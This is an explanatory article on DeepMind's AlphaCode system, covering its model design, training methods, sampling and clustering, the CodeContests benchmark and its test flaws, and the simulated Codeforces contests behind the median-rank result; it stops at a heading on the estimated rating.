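# AlphaCode (2022) and its median-competitor result on Codeforces

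## How AlphaCode produced its submissions

AlphaCode writes computer programs to solve programming contest problems. DeepMind, a London AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, announced it on 2 February 2022 in a blog post, *Competitive programming with AlphaCode*. A preprint with the technical details, *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* by Li, Choi and colleagues, came out the same month, and the journal *Science* published the work on 8 December 2022. For each problem, the system generated up to a million complete candidate programs (samples), discarded nearly all of them and submitted at most ten. DeepMind estimated that it ranked on average in the top 54.3% across ten simulated contests, meaning that 54.3% of participants did better.

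### The contest

In competitive programming contests, participants typically have about three hours to write programs that solve five to ten new algorithmic problems, and a server judges the programs automatically. DeepMind tested AlphaCode on Codeforces, which had more than 500,000 active users at the time and held weekly contests with tens of thousands of participants.

A problem statement is several paragraphs long. It usually presents the task through a story, then specifies the input and output formats and the limits on running time and memory. It ends with example tests, a few pairs of input and correct output that every contestant can see. Contestants can run a draft against these as often as they like. A submission counts as correct only if it passes all of a larger set of hidden tests within the limits. Contestants learn if their program failed, but not necessarily why.

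Codeforces contestants lose points for slow solutions and wrong attempts. Under the default rules written by Mike Mirzayanov, the site's founder, a round lasts two hours and a problem loses 1/250 of its initial value every minute. Each earlier attempt at the same problem deducts another 50 points, but the score can't fall below 30% of the initial value. Someone who solves a 500-point problem after an hour, on the third try, earns 500 − 120 − 100 = 280 points. During the round the server runs only a small set of "pretests". It runs the full set afterward, so a program that passed the pretests can still fail. Some rounds instead rank contestants by the number of problems solved and use penalty minutes only to break ties. Both schemes penalize a contestant who submits hundreds of guesses, and DeepMind's limit of ten submissions per problem imitates that penalty.

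### Where code generation stood in 2021

Before AlphaCode, language models could write short functions on request but could solve almost no contest problems. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, collected 10,000 problems from coding sites, sorted them into introductory, interview and competition levels, and counted a problem as solved only if the program passed every test. Their best model, a version of GPT-Neo with 2.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), solved 1.12% of the test problems and none at competition level. GPT-3, with a reported 175 billion parameters, solved 3 problems out of 5,000.

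OpenAI's Codex, a 12-billion-parameter model trained on public code, did a little better. According to *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), it solved 0.02% of the competition-level problems with one attempt per problem, and 3.23% with a thousand attempts, all of them judged. When OpenAI kept only the attempts that passed the example tests and judged five of those, Codex solved 3.08%. Filtering therefore preserved nearly all the benefit of a thousand attempts while only five were judged. AlphaCode applied the same idea on a far larger scale.

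Contest problems are harder than the short exercises on which Codex did well, partly because they are longer but mainly because they describe a goal and leave the contestant to find an algorithm that reaches it fast enough. The exercises usually specify what to implement.

### The model

AlphaCode is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind modern language models. It writes a program one token (a word or a fragment of text or code) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary of 8,000. The team chose a design with an encoder, which reads the whole problem statement, and a decoder, which writes the program. Statements are on average about twice as long as solutions, so the encoder takes up to 1,536 tokens and the decoder produces up to 768. The team trained models of five sizes, from 300 million to 41 billion parameters. The largest has 8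 encoder layers and 56 decoder layers.

Writing a million programs per problem takes a lot of computing time, and one feature of the design exists mainly to reduce it. To produce each token, a transformer compares a "query" for the current position with "keys" for all the earlier positions, and uses the result to mix the "values" stored at those positions. Many "heads" do this in parallel, normally each with its own keys and values. Shazeer (2019), in *Fast Transformer Decoding*, pointed out that the hardware has to reload all these keys and values for every new token, which limits the speed more than the arithmetic does. He had all the heads share a single set, which cut the decoder's time per token in his translation model from 46 microseconds to 3.8, with a slight loss of quality.

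The three smaller AlphaCode models follow Shazeer's scheme exactly. The 41-billion-parameter model has 48 query heads and 16 key-value heads, so three query heads share each key-value head. Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues later named this intermediate arrangement grouped-query attention in *GQA* (2023) and found that it keeps most of the speed of Shazeer's scheme while staying close to the quality of full multi-head attention. In DeepMind's comparison at one billion parameters, sharing keys and values made sampling roughly thirteen times faster.

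### Training on GitHub, then on contests

Training had two stages. In the first, pre-training, the team used 715 GB of code from public GitHub repositories as they stood on 14 July 2021, about 86 million files in twelve programming languages. C++ made up about 41% of the data and Python less than 8%. The team cut each file at a random point, fed the first part to the encoder and trained the decoder to predict the rest. They also masked some of the encoder's tokens and trained the encoder to predict them. They stopped training the largest model early for lack of computing resources, so it was trained on 967 billion tokens, compared with 1,250 billion for the 9-billion-parameter model.

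A model that has only been pre-trained can write fluent code, but it solves very few contest problems. In the second stage, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the model on CodeContests, a dataset of problems, solutions and tests that they assembled mostly from Codeforces and older collections. Its training set holds 13,328 problems with an average of more than 900 human submissions each, many of them incorrect. Because the dataset has many programs but relatively few problems, they changed the standard fine-tuning method in several ways.

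One change was tempering, which guards against overfitting, when a model fits its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. A transformer gives each possible next token a raw score, then turns the scores into probabilities. Tempering divides the scores by a number T, the temperature, before they become probabilities. A T below 1 widens the differences between the scores, and a T above 1 narrows them. AlphaCode's fine-tuning used T = 0.2. If there are two possible tokens and their scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring token gets a probability of 73% without tempering. With T = 0.2, the difference becomes 5 and the probability rises to 99.3%. The model can therefore fit the training data with scores that are close together, so training pushes them less toward extremes.

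Dabre and Fujita (2020) introduced the technique in *Softmax Tempering for Training Neural Machine Translation Models* and recommended the opposite setting, T above 1, which forces the scores apart and makes the finished model more decisive. They wanted a single best translation for each sentence, whereas AlphaCode needed a great many different programs, which may be why T below 1 suited it.

The team also fine-tuned the model on incorrect submissions. A line above each problem statement recorded whether the accompanying solution was correct, so the model could learn from both kinds while distinguishing between them. When generating programs, the team always set this line to "correct". They also trained a small network on top of the decoder to predict whether a submission was correct, but used it only as an extra training signal and not to choose submissions.

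### Why one correct program is enough

The remaining change is to the training objective. Ordinary training adjusts the model to raise the log probability it assigns to each token in the training solutions. The logarithm of a number near zero is a large negative number, so the model incurs a heavy loss wherever it gives some human solution almost no chance. If contestants solved a problem in four different ways, the model has to spread its probability over all four to avoid that loss. In a contest, however, a correct program that uses any one of the four methods is enough.

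Pang and He (2020), in *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations*, described this as a mismatch between recall (covering everything people wrote) and precision (making sure that what the model writes is good). Their remedy, called GOLD, came from work on summaries, questions and translations. AlphaCode used a variant with the gradient

$$\nabla L_{\text{GOLD}}(\theta) = -\sum_{s} P_\theta(s)\,\nabla \log P_\theta(s)$$

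Here θ stands for the model's parameters, s runs over the tokens of a training solution, and P_θ(s) is the probability that the model currently gives to that token. The first P_θ(s) is the only difference from the gradient of ordinary training. It gives more weight to tokens that already have a high probability and little weight to those with a low one. Because P∇log P equals ∇P, following this gradient raises the sum of the probabilities instead of the sum of their logarithms. A probability close to zero makes the sum of logarithms very negative but barely changes the sum of probabilities, so training can neglect a method the model is bad at and improve one it has nearly mastered.

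To keep training stable, the team replaced the weight P with its square root and set a minimum of 0.05. A token with probability 0.81 gets a weight of 0.9, one with probability 0.01 gets 0.1, and any token with probability below 0.0025 gets the minimum. GOLD also interfered with tempering at first. A newly pre-trained model's scores are far apart, and dividing them by 0.2 makes the probabilities so extreme that GOLD gives too many tokens very low weights. The team solved this by training briefly with tempering alone before starting GOLD.

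### A million different attempts

GOLD narrows the range of programs that a model tends to write, and a million near-copies of one wrong idea would not help, so the team varied the prompts. Half the samples were in Python and half in C++. Each prompt also included algorithm tags and a problem rating, Codeforces' measure of difficulty, which runs from 800 (easiest) to 3500. Fine-tuning used each problem's real tags and rating. Codeforces hides these until a contest is over, so during sampling the system chose tags at random from the 50 most popular and ratings at random from the whole range.

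The tags affect the output. In one Codeforces problem, the task is to find two numbers that leave the same remainder when they divide a given prime. A program can find them by trying candidates in a loop or by using a one-line argument from number theory. In runs of 2,048 samples, Li and colleagues got 29 correct programs with the tag "number theory" and 9 with "brute force". A random tag is often wrong for the problem, but with so many samples the system can tolerate this.

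Temperature was used again at this stage, this time to control the variety of the samples. Work on Codex had shown that the best temperature rises with the number of attempts, since with many attempts only the best one matters. For one mid-sized Codex model, it was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred. AlphaCode sampled at 0.25, which is not comparable to Codex's 0.8 because tempering had already trained AlphaCode's scores to lie close together. Relative to the 0.2 used in AlphaCode's training, 0.25 added some randomness. The exact sampling temperature made little difference over a wide range.

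### Filtering and clustering

The system then ran every sample on the example tests and discarded those that failed. This step, called filtering, removed about 99% of the samples but still left thousands of programs for many problems and tens of thousands for some.

Many of the surviving programs are the same program written differently, so choosing ten at random would waste submissions. AlphaCode instead clusters them by behaviour. The team trained a separate model, starting from the same GitHub pre-training, to write new test inputs from a problem statement. The system runs the surviving programs on these inputs and puts those that give identical outputs into one cluster. No one knows the correct outputs, but grouping does not require them. Some inputs break the problem's rules, and two correct programs may behave differently on them and land in separate clusters. These invalid inputs can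 still help to tell programs apart.

The system submits one program from the largest cluster, then one from the next largest, and so on, up to ten programs. If there are fewer than ten clusters, it returns to the largest and takes a program it has not yet submitted. This order did best in the team's trials. The team suggests this may be because programs can be wrong in many ways, while correct ones tend to give the same outputs and so collect in large clusters.

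One measure of such a system, 10@k, is the share of problems it solves when it draws k samples per problem and submits at most ten of them. It must choose the ten using only information a contestant could see, such as the example tests. Another measure, pass@k, is the share it solves when all k samples may be submitted to the hidden tests. A single correct program among 100,000 is enough for pass@100k, but it counts towards 10@100k only if it is among the ten submitted. pass@k is therefore an upper bound on what any selection method could achieve with the same samples, and the difference between the two measures is the share of problems lost because selection missed every correct sample.

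### A worked example

Li and colleagues illustrate the process with a moderately difficult Codeforces problem called Backspace, rated 1500. The input gives two strings, s and t. Someone types s from left to right but may replace any letter with a press of Backspace, which deletes the last letter still on the screen, if there is one. The program has to print YES if the result can be t, and NO otherwise. The strings may have up to 100,000 letters, so trying every combination of key presses would take too long.

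AlphaCode's correct solution works backwards from the ends of both strings, s and t. If the last letters match, it moves on to the next pair. If they differ, it drops two letters from s, because pressing Backspace instead of typing a letter also deletes the letter before it. If it matches every letter of t, the answer is YES.

The example tests contain four pairs of strings:

| s | t | Answer |
|---|---|---|
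| ababa | ba | YES |
| ababa | bb | NO |
| aaa | aaaa | NO |
| aababa | ababa | YES |

A much cruder program that only checks whether s ends with t also gets all four right. It fails on the hidden test with "wlclsnht" and "ct", where s does not end with t but the right key presses produce t. Filtering cannot catch this mistake, since the crude program passes everything that filtering checks.

Suppose the 41-billion-parameter model generates a million samples for Backspace. The preprint does not give the pass rate for this problem, but on average across all problems, 0.73% of the model's samples pass the example tests. At that rate, about 7,300 programs would remain. The system would run them on 50 generated inputs and group those that give the same outputs. Programs that only compare endings would form one cluster, and programs that correctly work backwards would form another, as long as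 at least one input makes their outputs differ. The system would then submit one program from each of the ten largest clusters.

Suppose 73 of the 7,300 programs, or 1%, are correct. Ten programs picked at random would include a correct one only about 10% of the time. With clustering, if the 73 share a cluster and it is among the ten largest, AlphaCode is certain to submit a correct program. Clustering fails when at least ten clusters of incorrect programs are larger than the correct one.

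Individual problems differed widely from the figure of 7,300. On the problems that the model went on to solve, the average pass rate was 1.47%, or about 14,700 programs per million. The system clustered only 8,192 of these because the team found no benefit in using more. Just over a third of the 117 problems that the team used for tuning had a pass rate clearly above zero. On nine of the 117, none of the million samples passed the example tests.

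## Benchmark experiments on the CodeContests dataset

DeepMind did most of its AlphaCode experiments on CodeContests because it needed a stable way to compare versions of the system without entering live contests. The dataset has 13,328 training problems, 117 validation problems, which the team used to tune the system, and 165 test problems. Li and colleagues split them by date. All the training data was public by 14 July 2021, the validation problems appeared between then and 20 September, and the test problems came later. Many contestants post their solutions online after a contest, so a random split could have leaked answers into the training data. Splitting by date meant the model could learn only from material that was also available to human contestants at the time.

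### Tests and false positives

Codeforces publishes its hidden tests after a contest but cuts off those longer than about 400 characters. A wrong program can pass all the remaining tests, which makes it a false positive.

The team created more tests by mutating existing inputs, either by flipping bits, raising or lowering integers, or swapping and changing characters. To find the expected output for a new input, they ran 30 correct human solutions on it and kept the input only if all 30 agreed. They stopped at 200 new tests per problem or ten hours of processor time. They also dropped evaluation problems that had fewer than five hidden or generated tests, or whose tests all had the same answer, since a program could pass the latter by always printing that answer, such as YES.

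To measure the effect, the team took 50 validation problems that the 1-billion-parameter model had apparently solved and read one accepted program for each. With the original tests, about 12 per problem, 62% of the accepted programs were wrong. The extra tests and problem filtering reduced this to 4%. The same check found that 60% of accepted programs were wrong for APPS and 30% for HumanEval, OpenAI's set of short programming exercises.

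However, 46% of the accepted programs were wrong or too slow, so about 42% gave the right answers but would have exceeded the contest's limits. Mutation changes an input's contents but mostly doesn't change its length, and only long inputs expose a slow program. For instance, a brute-force program for the Backspace problem would pass if all the test strings were short. These estimates are imprecise because they come from only 50 programs. The 95% confidence intervals are about 0.5% to 14% for wrong programs and about 32% to 61% for wrong or slow ones.

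The tests can also reject correct programs. About a quarter of the validation problems allow several correct outputs, but DeepMind's grader accepts only the output that most human solutions produced.

### Later audits

*CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that the CodeContests tests reject many correct programs. The team had a language model write a validator for each problem, a program that checks whether an input obeys the problem's rules. Only 67.1% of the 1.18 million generated tests passed. Mutation can turn a number that must be positive into zero, and the 30 human solutions may still agree on a meaningless output. The team then ran 1.72 million submissions already labelled correct or incorrect on 10,166 problems. On more than 4,000 of these problems, the CodeContests tests rejected at least 90% of the correct submissions. The team attributed this to the invalid inputs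 and to the lack of custom checkers for problems that accept several answers.

These figures mostly describe the training set, which makes up 98% of CodeContests. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) examined the 122 test-set problems that have Python solutions. On 35 of them, at least one solution that the dataset lists as correct failed the tests. This fault is milder than rejecting nearly all correct solutions, but it affects the problems on which DeepMind reported its scores.

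Some "correct" labels are also wrong. *Codehacks* (Hort and Moonen, 2025) describes a study of 939 CodeContests problems from the contest site AtCoder. Extra random tests exposed faulty programs among the accepted solutions to 43.1% of the problems. DeepMind's agreement check relied on labels of this kind.

Better tests are possible but hard to write. In *CodeContests-O*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had a language model repeatedly revise its tests after seeing which known submissions they had misjudged. On about 11 million submissions, the resulting tests accepted 89.37% of the correct ones and rejected 90.89% of the incorrect ones. In *CodeHacker*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) found about 6,000 submissions whose labels contradicted the verdicts of existing tests in CodeContests+. They built an agent that reads a program and searches for an input that breaks it, as Codeforces contestants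 do when they "hack" one another's solutions.

### Solve rates

The 41-billion-parameter model with clustering solved 34.2% of the validation problems with a million samples and ten submissions per problem. With 100,000 samples, it solved 31.8% of the validation problems and 29.6% of the test problems.

| Problems and samples drawn | 9B | 41B | 41B with clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation, 1,000 | 16.9% | 16.9% | 21.0% |
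| Validation, 10,000 | 22.6% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| Validation, 100,000 | 27.1% | 28.2% | 31.8% |
| Validation, 1 million | 30.1% | 31.8% | 34.2% |
| Test, 1,000 | 14.3% | 15.6% | 16.4% |
| Test, 10,000 | 21.5% | 23.2% | 25.4% |
| Test, 100,000 | 25.8% | 27.7% | 29.6% |

The difference between the validation and test scores is small given that the sets contain only 117 and 165 problems. However, the team had tuned the system on the validation set and acknowledged some overfitting. For example, pooling samples from the 41B and 9B models raised the validation score to 35.5%, so DeepMind used the pooled system in the Codeforces contests. On the test set, the pooled system did no better than the 41B model alone.

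The slow programs probably inflate these scores considerably. If 46% of the 41B model's accepted programs were also wrong or too slow, its 34.2% would shrink to about 18%. That is only a rough guess, because DeepMind checked the smaller model and read one program per problem, and some problems may have had a faster correct program among the ten submissions. Results by difficulty point the same way. These are the 41B model's rates with 100,000 samples:

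| Problem rating | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 800–1100 | 62.4% | 69.5% |
| 1200–1500 | 17.3% | 35.4% |
| 1600–1900 | 15.9% | 20.6% |
| 2000–2300 | 19.7% | 13.8% |
| 2400–2700 | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| 2800–3100 | 14.9% | 7.5% |
| 3200–3500 | 31.6% | 0.0% |

The model scored four times as high on the hardest validation problems as on those rated 2400–2700, a difference that is unlikely to reflect its real ability. Li and colleagues attribute it to tests that accepted slow programs and to the small number of problems, with only eight in the hardest group.

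The model also did much better on some topics than others. With 10,000 samples, it solved 33.8% of problems about bit manipulation and 28.2% of those tagged as mathematics, but only 8.8% of those that need dynamic programming (building an answer from the answers to smaller subproblems). It solved 14.9% of "constructive" problems, which ask for an object with certain properties. That figure may be low partly because many such objects can be valid, but the grader accepts only one.

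### Scaling with samples and model size

The solve rate rises roughly in a straight line when the number of samples k is on a logarithmic scale:

$$\text{solve rate} \approx a + m \log_{10} k$$

Each tenfold increase in samples raises the solve rate by about the same number of percentage points. pass@k follows this trend fairly closely, while 10@k falls slightly below it at the largest sample counts. Without clustering, the 41B model gained 7.0, 4.3 and 3.6 points on the validation set from three successive tenfold increases.

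Larger models gain more from additional samples. The 9B and 41B models both solved 16.9% of the validation problems with 1,000 samples, but increasing the number to a million raised the 41B model's solve rate by 14.9 percentage points and the 9B model's by 13.2. If the 9B model kept gaining 3 points per tenfold increase in samples, it would need about 3.7 million to match the 41B model's result with one million. Each sample from a larger model takes more computing, but Li and colleagues found that larger models eventually solved more problems with the same total amount of computing.

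Brown and colleagues found similar curves for newer models. Google's Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of CodeContests problems with one sample and 7.1% with 10,000, counting a problem as solved if any sample was correct. The Pythia models, which had seen less code in training, solved no problems even with 10,000 samples. Within a model family, the curves had the same S shape and slope, but larger models' curves were shifted to the left. AlphaCode's curves were steeper for larger models, which may be consistent with this pattern because all of its solve rates were below 40%. On the lower half of an S-curve, a shift to the left puts a model on a steeper part of the curve at any given number of samples.

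Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained why progress is so gradual. If each sample has a probability p of solving a problem, the chance that at least one of k independent samples solves it is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If p = 1/1,000, the chance that at least one sample is correct is about 10% with 100 samples, 63% with 1,000 and 99.995% with 10,000. A hundredfold increase in samples therefore takes a single problem from unlikely to be solved to nearly certain. The average solve rate over many problems rises slowly only because p varies enormously between them. For example, p might be near 1/1,000 for 5% of the problems, near 1/10,000 for another 5% and near 1/100,000 for another 5%. Each tenfold increase in samples would then make roughly one more group likely to be solved, adding about five percentage points to the average.

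More precisely, they proved that if the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1) for some positive b, then the negative logarithm of the average success rate falls as a power law, in proportion to k^(−b). The converse also holds under mild conditions. They confirmed the pattern on mathematics problems and on attempts to get models to answer harmful requests, but did not test it on programming contests. The result implies that the shape of AlphaCode's curve depends on the mix of problems as well as on the model.

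Drawing more samples also produces more wrong programs that happen to pass the tests. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied systems that sample until a program passes a weak set of tests. Such a system's accuracy cannot exceed the share of passing programs that are correct, however many samples it draws. On two sets of short exercises, this limit was lower for weaker models because a larger share of their passing programs were wrong. AlphaCode has ten submissions rather than one, but it filters with fewer than two example tests per problem on average, so the same effect may explain why the 10@k curve bends down. Some of the apparent gain from 100,000 to a million samples may also come from slow or wrong programs that the hidden tests missed.

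### Which components mattered

DeepMind measured what each of its training and selection methods contributed by starting with a 1B-parameter model with standard fine-tuning and adding the methods one at a time. The team fine-tuned at least three models for each setting and averaged their results on the validation set.

| Component added | 10@1k | 10@100k | 10@1M |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7% | 15.2% | 19.6% |
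| Masking encoder tokens | 6.6% | 17.0% | 20.7% |
| Tempering | 7.7% | 18.7% | 21.9% |
| Random tags and ratings | 6.8% | 19.3% | 22.4% |
| Training on labelled incorrect solutions | 10.6% | 20.2% | 23.2% |
| GOLD | 12.4% | 21.5% | 24.2% |
| Clustering | 12.2% | 24.1% | 28.4% |

Together, the six components raised 10@100k from 15.2% to 24.1%. Clustering added 2.6 points, more than any other component. It added 4.2 points with a million samples but nothing with 1,000, when there are few surviving programs to choose from. Training on incorrect solutions helped more with fewer samples, adding 3.8 points with 1,000 and 0.9 with 100,000. Some of the smaller gains are within the margin of error. Each component was also added on top of the earlier ones, so a different order might have changed their individual gains.

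Pre-training made a larger difference than all six. Before clustering, the 1B model pre-trained on the full GitHub data reached 21.5% on 10@100k, compared with 15.5% when pre-trained on Python code alone and 10.5% with no pre-training. Pre-training on a collection made up mostly of ordinary text gave 21.2%, although it was further behind the GitHub data with fewer samples.

When the system submitted ten random samples without filtering, the solve rate barely rose as the number of samples grew. Filtering and clustering improved it greatly but still left a large gap between 10@k and pass@k, which means the system often generated a correct program but failed to submit it. When Li and colleagues prompted the model for an "incorrect" solution instead of a correct one, 10@k fell but pass@k did not. The samples still included correct programs, but probably also more wrong ones that passed the example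 tests and took up the ten submissions.

### Copying

A high solve rate would mean little if AlphaCode had only memorised its training data. To test whether old solutions could be reused unchanged, DeepMind submitted one solution from each training problem to every validation problem and solved 0% of them. When the team split the problems at random instead of by date, the same method solved 4.1%, which shows how much a random split would have leaked. The 0% result rules out reusing those particular programs unchanged, but AlphaCode could still have adapted or combined old solutions.

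The team then looked for partial copying. They took 50 C++ and 50 Python solutions that AlphaCode had written for 16 validation problems, and found the longest stretch of text that each shared with the training data. AlphaCode's matches were slightly longer on average than those of human solutions, but about 3% of human solutions shared a stretch of over 600 characters with the CodeContests training data, compared with less than 1% of AlphaCode's. Most of the shared text was routine code for reading input. The team also broke 50 of AlphaCode's solutions into the pieces they shared with the training data and found no copied core logic. This is good evidence against copying long passages, but the analysis could miss a lightly rewritten solution because renaming a variable is enough to break a match. The analysis also covers only problems that AlphaCode could solve repeatedly.

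*An Empirical Evaluation of Competitive Programming AI* (Lertbanjongngam, Chinthanet and colleagues, 2022) independently compared 44 correct AlphaCode programs with 31,736 human programs for the same 22 problems. The AlphaCode programs came from DeepMind's website, one in C++ and one in Python for each problem. The paper measured similarity by breaking each program into overlapping runs of three tokens and dividing the number of runs that two programs share by the number in either. The average similarity between an AlphaCode program and the closest human program was 0.56 in C++ and 0.50 in Python. Four AlphaCode programs exactly matched a human one, all on problems rated 800, where there may be few natural ways to write a short solution. On average, only 3.30% of the three-token runs in AlphaCode's C++ programs, and 8.94% in its Python programs, appeared in none of the human programs.

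The researchers concluded that AlphaCode's code is a mixture of fragments from many human programs, but their data do not show whether it copied them. They did not measure how similar the human programs were to one another, so there is no baseline for the 0.56 figure. The fragments were also only three tokens long, so short that most programs would share nearly all of theirs with a thousand others. For problems from the validation set, the human solutions appeared after the training data was collected, so AlphaCode cannot have copied them from that data. It may have produced the same code because the problem required it.

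Lertbanjongngam and colleagues also measured speed by running the programs on large inputs for each problem and stopping any that took longer than five seconds. At least eight of the 22 C++ programs and five of the 22 Python programs ran out of time, often because of unnecessary nested loops. The sample is small and the researchers generated the inputs themselves, but the result fits DeepMind's finding that many accepted programs were too slow.

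### Rewording the problems

A model could also take a shortcut by ignoring most of the description and trying every standard method associated with a word such as "prime". Li and colleagues tested this by rewording a simplified Codeforces problem called Cherry, which asks for the largest product of two neighbouring numbers in a list. They drew 50,000 samples from the 1B model for each version and measured how many were correct.

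| Description | Correct samples |
|---|---|
| Original: largest product of two neighbours | 17.1% |
| Opposite: smallest product of two neighbours | 0.1% |
| Related: largest product of any two numbers | 3.2% |
| Underspecified: largest "function" of two neighbours | 0.03% |
| More verbose | 19.4% |
| Algorithm described in words | 19.7% |

The test measured how misleading wording affects the solve rate for the original problem, so the low figures for the altered tasks are a good sign. Changing one word changed what the model wrote, but longer or less mathematical wording did not lower the solve rate. These results rule out blind guessing from the general topic, at least for this one easy problem and this smaller model. They do not show that the model can work out an algorithm when the description gives no hint of one.

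A second experiment suggests that working out the algorithm from the description was harder for AlphaCode than implementing it. The team rewrote five problem descriptions to make the required algorithm more explicit. In one, Mocha and Math, a story about a schoolgirl repeatedly changing a sequence of numbers became a single sentence asking for the bitwise AND of all the numbers. The share of correct samples for that problem rose from 12% to 55%, and it also rose for the other four.

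The 1B model could also solve some problems without a description of the task. With about a thousand samples per problem, it solved 13.8% of the validation problems from the full text and 6.9% when the team left only the input and output specification and the examples. The specification often states what to print, which may be enough for an easy problem. When the team instead swapped variable names at random, so that the text no longer made sense, the solve rate fell only from 13.5% to 10.1%. The model must therefore have relied partly on other clues, although larger models were more sensitive to this kind of change.

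## The ten simulated Codeforces contests

CodeContests scores compare AlphaCode only with other models, so Li and colleagues also estimated where it would have finished against people in ten Codeforces contests. These were all the contests from 1 to 28 December 2021 with more than 5,000 participants. The training data ended before any of them began. Codeforces' servers judged the programs on the full tests and time limits, so slow programs that CodeContests accepted would normally fail.

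### How the team simulated a contest

The team submitted AlphaCode's programs after the contests had ended, using the accounts SelectorUnlimited, WaggleCollide and AngularNumeric. Una_Shem announced the news on Codeforces in February 2022 and invited other users to read the solutions there.

Codeforces scores depend on speed, so the team had to work out when each program would have been ready. They assumed that 7,500 of Google's TPU chips (processors built for neural networks) would draw samples throughout the contest while other machines ran the samples on the example tests. Clustering works best with plenty of surviving samples, so the system submitted programs for each problem at only three points:

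| Submissions | Share of contest elapsed | Samples that have passed the example tests |
|---|---|---|
| First 1 | 10% | about 41 |
| Next 5 | 50% | about 410 |
| Last 4 | 90% | 8,192 |

Either condition was enough to trigger a submission. The team treated every contest as two hours long and added two minutes for clustering. If few samples passed the example tests, the three points came at 14, 62 and 110 minutes. On easy problems enough samples passed almost immediately, and the first submission came at about minute 2. (The preprint labels the fractions as time left in the contest, but its recorded submission times fit only time elapsed.)

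The team then applied each contest's scoring rules, including the penalties for wrong attempts, to find where AlphaCode would have placed on the official scoreboard. They did not submit programs that looked obviously wrong on a quick reading and counted them as failed attempts, which could only lower the score.

### Where 54.3% comes from

The team ran the procedure three times, and AlphaCode's average rank was 60.3%, 50.8% and 51.9% in the successive runs, with a mean of 54.3%. The second and third runs reused the first run's samples because computing resources were limited. The team shuffled the samples to imitate drawing them in a different order, then clustered them using new test inputs and a new random seed. The spread of almost ten points therefore comes only from the order of the samples and the choice among them. Retraining the models or drawing new samples would probably have widened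 it.

| Contest | Problems solved in each run | Rank in each run | Average rank | Fastest timing | Slowest timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1591 | 2, 2, 2 | 53.6%, 39.7%, 39.7% | 44.3% | 43.5% | 74.5% |
| 1608 | 1, 1, 1 | 46.3%, 46.3%, 46.3% | 46.3% | 43.6% | 95.7% |
| 1613 | 1, 2, 2 | 75.6%, 68.2%, 54.5% | 66.1% | 59.8% | 75.0% |
| 1615 | 1, 1, 1 | 91.2%, 47.2%, 48.9% | 62.4% | 60.5% | 90.4% |
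| 1617 | 1, 1, 1 | 72.9%, 75.9%, 72.9% | 73.9% | 65.1% | 82.3% |
| 1618 | 3, 4, 3 | 62.3%, 32.1%, 62.3% | 52.2% | 32.2% | 53.5% |
| 1619 | 2, 2, 2 | 47.2%, 47.3%, 47.2% | 47.3% | 47.1% | 88.1% |
| 1620 | 1, 2, 1 | 64.4%, 61.1%, 64.4% | 63.3% | 54.0% | 75.1% |
| 1622 | 1, 1, 2 | 68.6%, 68.6%, 61.5% | 66.2% | 57.5% | 81.6% |
| 1623 | 2, 2, 2 | 20.9%, 20.9%, 20.9% | 20.9% | 20.6% | 55.3% |
| Average | 1.5, 1.8, 1.7 | 60.3%, 50.8%, 51.9% | 54.3% | 48.4% | 77.2% |

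The last two columns show the ranks for the same solved problems and wrong attempts, but with the smallest and largest possible time penalties. The average rank would have been 48.4% if every correct program had been submitted immediately, and 77.2% if every one had been submitted at the last moment. The estimate of 54.3% is much closer to the lower figure because AlphaCode, like most contestants, solved easy problems early.

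Li and colleagues present this range as the effect of using more or fewer chips. However, with fewer chips, AlphaCode would also draw fewer samples and would probably solve fewer problems. The slowest timing doesn't account for this, so a much smaller system could have ranked below 77.2%.

In the second and third runs, the team also submitted more than ten programs per problem. The average rank improved to 48.8%, even with penalties for the extra wrong attempts. With the ten-submission limit, the same two runs averaged about 51.4%, so removing the limit gained about 2.5 points. The 54.3% average is not a fair baseline for this gain because it includes the first run. AlphaCode used an average of 28.8 submissions per solved problem without the limit and 2.4 with it. One problem took 360 submissions, and the hardest problem it solved, rated 1800, took 92 and so does not count towards the 54.3%.

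### What a median rank took

AlphaCode usually had to solve one or two easy problems quickly to finish near the middle of the rankings. It solved 15 problems across the ten contests in the first run, 18 in the second and 17 in the third, with at most ten submissions per problem. Fourteen of the 15 problems solved in the first run were rated between 800 and 1300, and the other was rated 1700.

Contest 1623 was AlphaCode's best result. The announcement by darkkcyan (2021), *Codeforces Round #763 (Div. 2)*, lists five problems worth 500, 1,000, 1,750, 2,500 and 2,750 points. In all three runs, AlphaCode solved the first two at minute 14 without a wrong attempt. Under Codeforces' default rules, they would earn 472 and 944 points, or 1,416 of a possible 8,500. That was enough for the top 20.9%. If AlphaCode had submitted both solutions at the end of the two hours, they would have earned 780 points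 and it would have ranked in the top 55.3%.

Speed mattered even more in contest 1608, where AlphaCode solved only the easiest problem. It solved it at minute 2 on the first attempt and ranked in the top 46.3%. With the slowest timing, the same program would have ranked in the top 95.7%. About half of the participants therefore scored between these two results, and much of AlphaCode's advantage over them came from the speed of 7,500 chips.

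In contest 1613, the first run solved a problem rated 1200 but missed two easier ones, and ranked in the top 75.6%. The second and third runs solved that problem and one of the easier ones. The second run solved the 1200-rated problem in 110 minutes after eight wrong attempts and ranked in the top 68.2%. The third solved it in 19 minutes after four wrong attempts and ranked in the top 54.5%.

Wrong attempts could hurt a run's ranking just as much. All three runs solved the same single problem in contest 1615, but the first made four wrong attempts and ranked at 91.2%, while the other two made none and ranked at 47.2% and 48.9%. The first run would have ranked at 91.2% even with no time penalty. Without the wrong attempts, its average over the ten contests would have been about 56% instead of 60.3%.

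AlphaCode also missed some problems that people found easy. In contest 1618, the first run solved one easy problem and two others rated 1300 and 1700, but missed another easy one rated 800. The second run solved all four and ranked at 32.1%, compared with 62.3% for the first run.

### The estimated rating of 1238

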